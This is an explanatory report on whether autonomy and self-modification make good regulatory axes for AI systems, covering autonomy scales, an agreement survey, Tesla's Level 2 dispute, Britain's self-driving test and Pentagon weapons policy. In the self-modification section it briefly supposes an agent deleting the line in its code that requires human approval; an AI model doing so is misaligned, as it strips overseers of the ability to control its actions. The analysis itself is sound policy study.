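# Classifying AI systems by degree of autonomy: are autonomy and self-modification good regulatory axes?

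## What autonomy and self-modification mean, and what a regulatory classification has to do

Governments, standards bodies and companies often classify AI systems by autonomy, the extent to which a system operates without human involvement in a given deployment. Autonomy scales exist for cars, weapons, medical software and AI agents (AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages). A system's place on the scale can determine what its maker must test, what its user must supervise, or whether anyone may sell it. Some newer rules and company policies also consider self-modification, in which a system changes its own weights, memory, instructions or code, or helps build its successor.

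A regulatory axis is a property that a rule uses to sort systems and give them different duties. Autonomy and self-modification are unusual axes because neither is itself a harm. Regulators use them as proxies because they are easier to observe than the harm they are meant to track. It is still unclear how good these proxies are, partly because people use the word "autonomy" for several different things.

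### Autonomy, agency, capability and permission

Suppose a company uses two systems. One is a leading language model that can plan and carry out the move of a whole database, but the company requires an engineer to approve every command before it runs. The other is a twelve-line script that deletes all files older than thirty days, every night at two, and nobody has looked at it since its author left. The script is far less capable than the model but far more autonomous, and it is probably more likely to destroy the company's records.

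Capability is what a system can do when tested, regardless of what its owner allows. Permitted autonomy is how far a system may act without asking a person, and exercised autonomy is how far it actually does. These two kinds of autonomy can easily differ. The engineer who approves each of the model's commands is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. If by the end of the week the engineer is clicking "approve" without reading the commands, the model is running more or less by itself, even though its permitted autonomy has not changed.

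*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates agency from autonomy, after noting that earlier writers had used the words interchangeably. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out (with "intention" read loosely enough to cover software), and autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to run without its user. Giving the office model a new tool raises its agency, while making it ask before using the tool lowers its autonomy. The "user" in that definition may be another AI agent, so an agent that constantly takes orders from a second agent could count as having little autonomy even if no person is involved. A regulator who cares about human oversight therefore has to ask about human involvement specifically.

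*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that law can regulate agency and autonomy separately. For example, a data-protection rule that keeps an agent out of a database limits its agency, while a rule that reserves a decision for a person limits the agent's autonomy.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which cannot show how much user involvement an agent asks for. Some organisations do assess capability and autonomy separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework that a large company wrote for its own governance reviews, has reviewers give each agent two grades on five-level scales, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. The capability grade informs the autonomy grade but does not determine it, so a very capable agent can still be allowed little autonomy.

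### Where the scales come from

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a person on the surface could operate a vehicle and its mechanical arms on the seabed. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone, so the practical solution was to give the computer small parts of the work. For example, the operator of a manipulator then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could program the arm to grip a nut, turn it half a turn and pull. If the resistance passed a set force, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, control went back to the operator.

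Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible divisions of labour between a person and a computer in ten levels. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action and gives the person a limited time to stop it. At level 7 it acts first and must report afterwards, and at level 10 it decides and acts without consulting or informing the person. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has fallen asleep, the computer can't act at level 5 but can carry out any action it chooses at level 6.

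Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the levels by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and letting the level of automation differ from stage to stage.

Once the stages are separate, a single number cannot describe a system. An aircraft-mounted detector scans video of the sea and marks possible swimmers for the crew, who decide whether to start a rescue. It is highly automated in gathering and analysing, and not at all in deciding and acting. A landmine, which *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) gives as an example of a wholly autonomous device that is not AI, is nearly the opposite: it takes one crude reading, analyses almost nothing, and acts irreversibly. Averaging the four stages could give both systems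 similar scores, and scoring by the most automated stage would rate both as fully autonomous. Scoring by the last stage alone would put the detector at the bottom of the scale, even though the crew cannot decide whether to rescue a swimmer whom both they and the detector have missed.

Some specialists doubt the stages as well as the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to fellow human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in real control rooms and plants. If they are right, a level describes only the nominal division of work between person and machine, and a regulator can learn little from it about how well the person will supervise. The single scale of levels is still used despite this criticism. The six levels of driving automation are based on it,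 and a recent scale for AI agents has five levels, one for each role the user can play.

### Four ways for a system to change itself

Another meaning of autonomy, which competes with this one, has nothing to do with supervision. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces it to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. On their account, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. The nightly script has no autonomy by that standard, because its author specified everything it does. It is clearer to treat learning as a separate property, because it varies independently. A spam filter that retrains every night changes constantly but can do little damage, while an agent whose model never changes can run unattended for days.

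Self-modification takes at least four forms. The most literal is a change of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A system that continues training after release changes its weights. The developer can keep a copy of the old weights, compare the two versions on the same tests, and go back if the new one is worse.

Stored memory changes an agent's behavior without changing the model's weights. The agent writes notes to a file during one session and reads them in the next, so what it wrote earlier affects what it does later. As the notes accumulate, a test of the model before release becomes a less reliable guide to the agent's behavior.

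An agent may also edit the standing instructions it receives at the start of each task, or the code around the model that determines which tools it has and when it must stop for approval. An agent can use this kind of self-modification to raise its exercised autonomy without permission, for example by deleting the line that requires approval.

Last, a system can help train its successor by writing training code, producing data or running experiments. This is "self-modification" only in a loose sense, because the system itself does not change. The effect appears in a different model, perhaps months later, after many people have contributed to it.

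A rule that mentions only weights misses the other three forms, but a rule that covers all four needs some further threshold to exclude assistants that merely store facts such as a user's birthday. When a system has learned from its surroundings after release, it can also be hard to assign responsibility for a harm, because the cause could be the developer's design or the data that an operator fed it.

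### Switches, ladders and matrices

A rule-maker must choose both a property to classify by and a form for the classification. Most existing schemes take one of three forms: a yes-or-no test, a series of ranked levels, or a matrix.

A switch is a yes-or-no test. The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, used one in its 2020 guidance on AI and human well-being, which applied to "semi-autonomous or autonomous" computer-controlled systems that reach decisions by independent inference and adapt to their context. A program that only arranges information for a human expert and never adapts falls outside that definition. Switches are easy to remember and apply. But autonomy and adaptation are matters of degree, so any cutoff will exempt some systems that deserve scrutiny or burden some that do not.

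A ladder sorts systems into tiers with rising duties. In 2019 the German government's Data Ethics Commission proposed five tiers, from no regulation to a complete ban, with a system's tier depending on how likely and how severe the harm from it would be. Sheridan and Verplank's scale is also a ladder, but its rungs are degrees of autonomy. Much of the dispute over autonomy as a regulatory axis is about what should define the rungs. Harm is the more direct choice but is harder to work with, because someone has to estimate it in advance, often someone inside the organisation that wants to deploy the system. An executive under pressure to cut costs would prefer few red flags, and a project manager would prefer to deal with a problem locally rather than report it and perhaps lose the project.

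A matrix grades several properties at once. The 2022 framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers a system's context, data, model and output, each with subdivisions, and autonomy is one entry among many. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents on the complexity of their goals and their generality, meaning the range of roles and tasks they can handle, as well as their autonomy. With a matrix, a regulator can record that a hospital is a critical setting but that its staff time-tracking software is not a critical system. Filling one in takes a lot of expert time, the properties overlap, and the categories go out of date as the technology changes. Rule-makers can also combine the forms, for instance by using a switch to decide what the rule covers and a ladder to decide how strictly it applies.

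### Can people agree on a system's level?

All three forms depend on different people giving the same system the same label. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested this. Working with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security, Aiken built four classification frameworks. In late 2020, 361 members of the American public, recruited through an online labour marketplace, used them to make 1,831 classifications. Each respondent read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer, an iceberg detector or a program that plays Go. A label counted as consistent if at least 65 percent of respondents chose it.

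In three of the frameworks, respondents rated systems on just two properties, autonomy and impact. With the best of these, they labelled impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy for two. In the fourth framework, which had nine properties, respondents agreed on the autonomy of one of seven systems, a predictor of drug interactions, and 76 percent of them rated its autonomy medium, whereas the experts had rated it low.

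Aiken also calculated how often any two respondents agreed. Agreement reached 94 percent on the impact of the missile defence system. In one framework, it fell to 28 percent on the autonomy of both the search-and-rescue detector and a tool that scores the quality of face photographs. That framework had four levels, so people choosing at random would have agreed about 25 percent of the time.

The wording of the levels made some difference. The best two-property framework named what a system does unaided ("perception", "decision", "action"), which is close to the stages of the 2000 model, while the others used amounts such as "high" or "some". The systems whose autonomy people labelled consistently tended to be the most autonomous ones. That is awkward for a regulator, since a threshold is most likely to sit in the middle of the scale.

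These results have limitations. The respondents were laypeople with a paragraph of description each, and an inspector with access to the system would know more. The 65 percent threshold is also strict. With a simple majority as the standard, the share of consistent autonomy labels more than doubled in three of the four frameworks. Government officials who took the survey showed the same gap, with consistent labels for 57 percent of impact ratings and 29 percent of autonomy ratings, but there were only eleven of them. Impact ratings can also be unreliable. About 64 percent of respondents thought the face-photograph tool posed a risk to fundamental rights, though developers used it only to check image quality, and Aiken suspects that press coverage of facial recognition influenced the answers. Still, the survey is direct evidence that a system's autonomy is harder to judge than it sounds, and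 harder to judge than how much the system could hurt someone.

### Five tests for a regulatory axis

Agreement between observers is only one of the things a regulator needs. A property that is to carry legal duties should pass five tests.

1. Someone outside the company can observe it. A property that only the developer can see leaves the regulator with the developer's word.
2. It is hard to game. If adding an "approve" button moves a product down a tier, companies will add the button, whether or not anyone reads what they are approving.
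3. It tracks harm. Systems higher on the axis should, on the whole, do more damage when they fail, or damage that is harder to undo. The deletion script and the office model show how an axis can fail here.
4. It stays stable as technology changes. A definition tied to one technique ages quickly, and one tied to what a system does or causes should last longer.
5. It points to someone who can act. A label is of little use unless it lands on a person or firm with the power to change the system, stop it or repair the damage.

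The tests conflict. Because the maker supplies it, a declared level of autonomy is about the easiest property to observe and also about the easiest to manipulate. Reversibility, meaning whether an action's effect can be undone, at what cost and how soon, probably tracks harm better, but it depends on the deployment. For example, an office with backups can restore the files a script deletes, while an office without them may lose the files permanently.

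## Cars: the six levels of driving automation and Tesla's Level 2 label

Cars show how a maker's declared level of autonomy can carry legal duties. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE, an engineering association, first issued it in January 2014 as a recommended practice, so it is binding only where a government writes it into a rule. California did so, and whether a system was Level 2 or Level 3 determined whether a company needed the state's permission to test its cars on public roads.

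### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

To place a feature on the scale, a car maker has to decide who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the feature should work. SAE calls the combination of steering, speed control and watching the road the "dynamic driving task", which doesn't include choosing the destination.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Where it should work |
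|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | User, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
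| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and comes to roadworks where the lane markings disappear. If the feature is Level 2, the driver should already have seen the cones and taken the wheel. If it is Level 3, the driver may have been reading messages, so the car has to detect that it can't continue and alert the driver in time to take over. A Level 4 car can't depend on anyone taking over, so if it can't continue, it has to bring itself to a safe state, for instance by stopping on the shoulder.

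The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most legally, because at Level 3 the car takes over watching the road from the driver. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5.

A level applies to a feature, and only while that feature is on. The same car can therefore be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 4 while it parks itself in a garage. SAE leaves some useful automation off the scale, such as automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, because it intervenes only for a moment.

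### The level follows the maker's intention

SAE defines each level by the roles the design gives to the person and the system, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who looks at a phone while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and the feature is still Level 1. A car can therefore operate with much more autonomy in practice than its level indicates.

Under the 2021 version of J3016, a feature's level follows its "production design intent", meaning what the maker plans for the finished product. A feature designed for Level 4 therefore stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Companies that develop driverless taxis usually begin with an employee behind the wheel, ready to brake. If the level depended on what happened on the road, such a prototype would count as Level 2, and a developer could escape the rules for testing automated cars by putting an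 employee in the driver's seat.

The drawback is that intentions are hard to inspect. An inspector can measure how quickly a car brakes for a pedestrian, but must rely on the company's design documents or its word to learn what the engineers intended.

The level is also not a safety rating. A Level 4 feature that runs red lights is still Level 4. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) accuses the industry of gaming oversight by promoting J3016, "explicitly not a safety standard", as the basis for safety regulation. It also describes a "Level 2 loophole" that lets companies put autonomous test vehicles on the road without following the rules for them. The dispute over Tesla is about whether the company used this loophole.

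### Tesla's two descriptions of Full Self-Driving

Tesla sold Full Self-Driving (FSD) as an add-on to Autopilot, its standard driver assistance. In October 2020, it began giving a "beta" version to a limited number of employees and customers (Insurance Journal, 2021). Under California's rules, a car with a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature is an "autonomous vehicle". Its maker needs one permit to test it and another to deploy it to the public, and the test drivers must be the maker's employees, contractors or designees. These requirements don't apply to a car whose features stop at Level 2.

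Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that FSD was a Level 2 feature. Its November 2020 letter, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In a second letter that December, quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla said it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system", so the final release would also be Level 2.

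Tesla's statements to buyers and investors described more automation than Level 2. Its website described a system "designed to be able to conduct" short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In January 2021 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably than a human within the year. California DMV officials raised the discrepancy with Tesla's staff on a call that March. In a memo afterwards (California DMV, 2021), they wrote that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality", attributing the point to an Autopilot engineer. They also put the pilot at 824 vehicles, 753 of them with employees and 71 with other people.

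In September 2021, JURIST published the fullest case against the Level 2 label, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, by William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety.

1. Under J3016, the level depends on what the maker intends the finished feature to do.
2. Tesla's published description fits the definition of Level 4 almost term by term. Short and long trips are "sustained" driving, "almost all circumstances" is a set of conditions short of everywhere, and "no action required" means that the system does all the driving and also deals with failures.
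3. A human who supervises during testing doesn't lower the level.
4. Tesla selected its beta users and called them testers, so their cars were test vehicles.
5. FSD beta was therefore at Level 4, and California's rules applied to it. Even if Tesla expected its eventual customers to take over after a failure, the feature would only drop to Level 3, which the rules also cover.

Under California's rules, a "designee" who tests for a manufacturer has to drive the manufacturer's cars, and Tesla's customers were driving their own. Widen and Koopman therefore also concluded that the customers were not testing, and that Tesla had deployed an autonomous vehicle without a deployment permit.

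They also read Tesla's letters and found no plain statement that the beta itself was Level 2. The November letter was about what the software could do at the time, which is irrelevant if intention determines the level. The December letter was about a "final release", which Tesla could postpone indefinitely by keeping the feature in beta.

But the December letter is also the best evidence against them. If the level depends on what the maker intends for the finished product, then it matters that Tesla told a regulator in writing that the finished product would be Level 2. A company may tell its regulator one thing and its customers another, and what Tesla told customers brought in money. Still, an outsider who wants to know what Tesla intended has two statements from the same company, and J3016 is a set of definitions that doesn't give anyone the job of choosing between them.

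Widen and Koopman's third step also had a legal weakness, because it relied on a sentence about test drivers that California had not adopted. The state's regulations referred to an older version of J3016 without that sentence, as Bryant Walker Smith's *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) mentions in passing.

Smith reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He distinguishes a feature's functional level (what its developer assumes it can do now) from its aspirational level (what the developer hopes it will do eventually). He agreed with Tesla that FSD was functionally a driver assistance system, since it clearly needed an attentive driver. But its name and "beta" tag showed that Tesla was aiming for automated driving. California's legislature had also made rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and those rules would apply to nothing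 if a car that still needs a driver could never be an autonomous vehicle.

Smith's two levels explain the dispute better than J3016 does, because both sides could be right, each about a different level. They also show that California had to decide which level to regulate by. The functional level is most useful for a safety rule about today's traffic. But a rule about experiments on public roads has to use the aspirational level, because companies test a system when it doesn't work well enough yet.

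### What the regulators did

California's DMV challenged Tesla's advertising rather than moving FSD up a level. It filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV also objected to the sentence about trips with "no action required", because cars with these features could not drive autonomously when Tesla published it and still could not in 2025.

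Widen and Koopman had used that sentence as proof of a Level 4 design, and had warned that if Tesla denied intending one, its sales message would be misleading. The DMV in effect took the second position. It described FSD as driver assistance and held Tesla's advertising to that description.

The judge had proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". By then Tesla had renamed its other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. The remedy changed Tesla's marketing but not its cars. A few days before the announcement, Tesla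 had sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes an investigation it opened on October 7, 2025 into an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. Tesla had earlier applied the Level 2 label to a pilot of 824 vehicles, and the label now covered nearly 2.9 million.

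NHTSA began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, which injured 23 people and killed none. In most of the reports, a car with FSD on either drove through a red light, sometimes after stopping completely, or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem.

NHTSA recorded that Tesla "characterizes" FSD as Level 2 and did not dispute the label. Its investigators are examining whether the driver can do the job that Level 2 requires. They are looking at what warning the car gives before it does something unexpected and how long the driver has to react, because in some reports the car changed into an oncoming lane with little notice. Whether the driver can do this job is a better question than which level FSD belongs to, because if a car can cross a double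 yellow line before an attentive person can stop it, that person is not really supervising it, even if the maker intended them to.

Answering that question takes a long time. In January 2026 Tesla asked for an extension because its keyword search for traffic violations had left 8,313 records to check by hand. NHTSA gave it until February 23 (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still open in March. That month, Electrek reported, the agency stepped up a separate inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

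None of this shows how dangerous FSD is compared with a human driver. Fifty-eight reports from 2.9 million cars can't give a crash rate without the distance driven with the feature on, and drivers probably don't report every red light the car runs. Tesla says FSD is far safer than a human, but a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading and complains of gaps in the agency's own data. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deadly US crashes to the record, but federal redactions limit what the public can learn about them. Outsiders therefore can't check the automation level of the most common disputed feature on the road or the harm it causes.

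Tesla now has a car on the road whose level is much less open to argument. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Occupants have no controls to take over with, so they can't fill the driver's role at Level 2. This doesn't prove that Widen and Koopman were right about 2021, because Tesla could have changed its plans in the five years since or built the Cybercab as a separate product.

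Tesla's own word still matters a great deal for safety certification, because Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard that applies to it. NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some of the standards don't apply to such a car. In October, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition to decide whether to investigate Tesla's robotaxis. The petition, described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), alleges that the robotaxis speed past schools and includes three video links.

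### Britain's single line

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a single test instead of six levels, and a minister decides whether a vehicle passes. The Act followed *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform.

A vehicle "satisfies the self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and if it is capable of doing so "safely and legally". The maker's intention matters here, as it does in J3016, but the test adds a factual requirement, which the authorities can check against the places and conditions where the car will drive.

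"Autonomously" also has a narrow meaning. According to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), equipment must control the vehicle, and no person should need to control it or monitor it or its surroundings. The law firm Slaughter and May concludes in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* that a "hands off, eyes on" feature, which steers by itself while the driver keeps watching, should fail this test. FSD (Supervised), as Tesla describes it, would also fail.

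The self-driving test in British law doesn't use the SAE levels, though policy papers sometimes describe the law as resting on them. The Law Commissions borrowed much of SAE's vocabulary, including the term "dynamic driving task", and their report explains the levels. But they drew the line between self-driving and other vehicles for their own reasons, and it doesn't match any boundary on SAE's scale.

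The mismatch is at Level 3, where SAE expects the user to respond when the car asks for help and also to notice certain failures unprompted, such as a burst tyre. Some countries have added to this list. Germany expects the user to react to "obvious circumstances", and the Law Commissions discuss how France and Australia treat approaching emergency vehicles. But a user who has to notice a siren must still pay some attention to their surroundings. The Law Commissions concluded that the user should have to respond only to a "transition demand", a clear signal to more than one of the senses that leaves enough time to understand the situation. A Level 3 feature that relies on its user to hear an ambulance would therefore have trouble passing their proposed test.

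The single line has two practical purposes in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*. It determines who is responsible for the driving, and it is meant to prevent the crashes that happen when people believe that a driver assistance feature frees them from paying attention. Both purposes require a yes-or-no answer, because a court can't treat someone as partly the driver and a person on a motorway needs to know whether to watch the road.

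Once a car has passed, the company that put it forward becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". Under the Law Commissions' scheme, the company must first show that it has the reputation and money for the role. When the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" instead of a driver. Under sections 46 and 47 of the Act, a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, with some exceptions. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator raises it with the company, and the Law Commissions recommended letting the regulator issue warnings and fines or withdraw the authorisation. The person keeps the duties that software can't perform, such as buying insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

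Some cars will have no user-in-charge, so everyone inside will be a passenger and a licensed operator will have to oversee the journey. In either case, the insurer pays injured people directly under an earlier Act, from 2018, so they don't have to work out who was at fault. Some researchers want to assign liability for AI agents in the same way.

The Act also sets a safety standard, which J3016 does not. The Law Commissions had consulted on several, including "safer than the average human driver" and "as safe as a competent and careful driver". The first is easier to meet because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or texting. Parliament chose the careful driver as its benchmark, and the government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with these vehicles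 than without them.

Companies still have a reason to claim a low level when the law draws only one line. A British company can decline to apply for authorisation, sell a very capable feature as driver assistance, and leave its customers responsible for the driving, much as Tesla does in the United States. The Law Commissions tried to make this less attractive by proposing two criminal offences, one for calling an unauthorised feature "self-driving" and one for misleading drivers into thinking they needn't watch the road. These offences would make it hard for a company to keep its liability low while advertising a car that drives itself. Whether this works in practice is still unknown. The official text of the Act marks all of Part 1, which contains the self-driving test and the authorisation scheme, as "prospective", meaning it has yet to come into force.

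### What the levels settled, and what they didn't

J3016 has succeeded as a vocabulary. NHTSA cited the relevant section of J3016 to define the driving task when it wrote to Tesla in its inquiry into poor visibility. Tesla used the same terms in its letters to California, as did critics who thought the company was misusing them. The shared terms let people who agreed on little else say exactly where they disagreed. Laypeople in Aiken's survey could not do this with the terms "high" and "some" autonomy.

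At its two ends, the scale also makes clear whose job it is to drive. A driver using cruise control still has that job, but a passenger in a Level 4 taxi doesn't. Lawmakers can use this distinction as a starting point for assigning duties, as the Law Commissions did.

People get confused about the middle levels, which also have the most cars. At Level 2, a person must watch closely while the machine does nearly all the work, and people are bad at this kind of supervision. The better the feature performs, the less reason the driver has to stay alert, a problem known as automation complacency. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told TribLive that more and more systems on the market "blur the line between assistance and automation".

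Courts have treated the line as clear. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) describes two prosecutions of people in charge of automated cars, one of them over deaths in California involving what Tesla says was a Level 2 feature. Prosecutors in both cases held that the human was ultimately responsible. Complacency was no defence, though it may have helped keep the two defendants out of jail.

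That result follows from the label, and it blames a driver who can do very little about the cause. A driver at Level 2 can brake or take the wheel if there is time, but only Tesla can change how the software behaves at a red light, and it can do so for a whole fleet with an over-the-air update. Yet Tesla decides which level to declare, and by declaring Level 2 it leaves the legal duty to drive safely with the customer.

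## Weapons: autonomy categories and human judgment over the use of force

Weapons policy uses fewer categories than SAE's six levels. The US Department of Defense classifies armed systems as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and a weapon's category helps determine whether three senior officials must approve it before the military develops or uses it. The department writes this rule, applies the label and operates the weapon, so it regulates itself. Governments have spent more than ten years at the United Nations trying to agree on international rules.

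### The two categories in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it added a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The document history in GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists no later version.

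Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator once someone switches it on. This applies even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the targets.

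A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. If an operator fires a missile at six tanks crossing a bridge, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sets it to find tanks of the same model in the valley, it is autonomous, even if those six are the only ones there.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. An inspector could not be sure of such a missile's category by examining it, because the category depends partly on how the crew plans to use it. SAE's levels have a similar weakness, since they depend on what the car maker intends.

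### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons are exempt

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request input from the operator. They also check how the design deals with risks to people and things that are not targets.

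An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that it falls outside the original approval. The directive doesn't distinguish between a change that engineers make and one that a system makes by learning.

Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review. So do three groups of autonomous weapons:

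- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

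The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. Aiken's example of a wholly autonomous device, the landmine, is therefore outside the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said cyber systems were exempt because other policies already covered them.

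Outsiders can't tell how often the reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through one. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, every candidate was exempt, or the reviews were secret.

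### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons in both categories must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but the word can't mean that a person must approve every strike, because then no autonomous weapon could pass the review. The officials look for human judgment in the planning and use of the weapon as a whole.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy radars before an air raid. The commander studies the area, checks whether any civilian radar there gives off similar signals, chooses a one-hour window, and launches munitions that will attack any radar matching a set profile. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The commander may still have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the directive by choosing the place, time and kind of target. With a human in the loop, each munition would have to report what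 it had found and wait for permission to strike.

Requiring an operator to approve each strike isn't always more careful than having a commander decide in advance, because a hurried operator may approve requests without reading them, like the engineer supervising the office model. But the commander's judgment can go out of date before the weapon strikes.

Lawyers disagree about how much a person must verify before launching an autonomous weapon. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can fully meet it at activation if the weapon has not yet found its target. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must finish verifying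 before launch. That is probably feasible only if the weapon's possible targets, area and running time are tightly limited.

Mikolaj Firlej and Araz Taeihagh's *Regulating Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares US policy on weapons with US policy on cars. In defence, people fear that humans will lose control over decisions about life and death, whereas in transport much of the expected benefit comes from removing the human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh propose distinguishing direct from indirect human control, partly to avoid arguments about the word "autonomy". In the radar example, approving a strike would be direct control, and choosing the area beforehand would be indirect. The distinction helps describe a system, but it doesn't settle how much indirect control is enough.

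### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, had recommended against levels of autonomy a few months before the first directive. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), found that the department's many studies of such levels did little to help designers. Levels draw attention to the computer, but a mission's success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. A system can also be at several levels at once, like a drone that navigates by itself while a person controls its camera and weapons.

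The Board wanted the military to use autonomy "more aggressively", according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. By autonomy, it meant automating a particular function within programmed limits.

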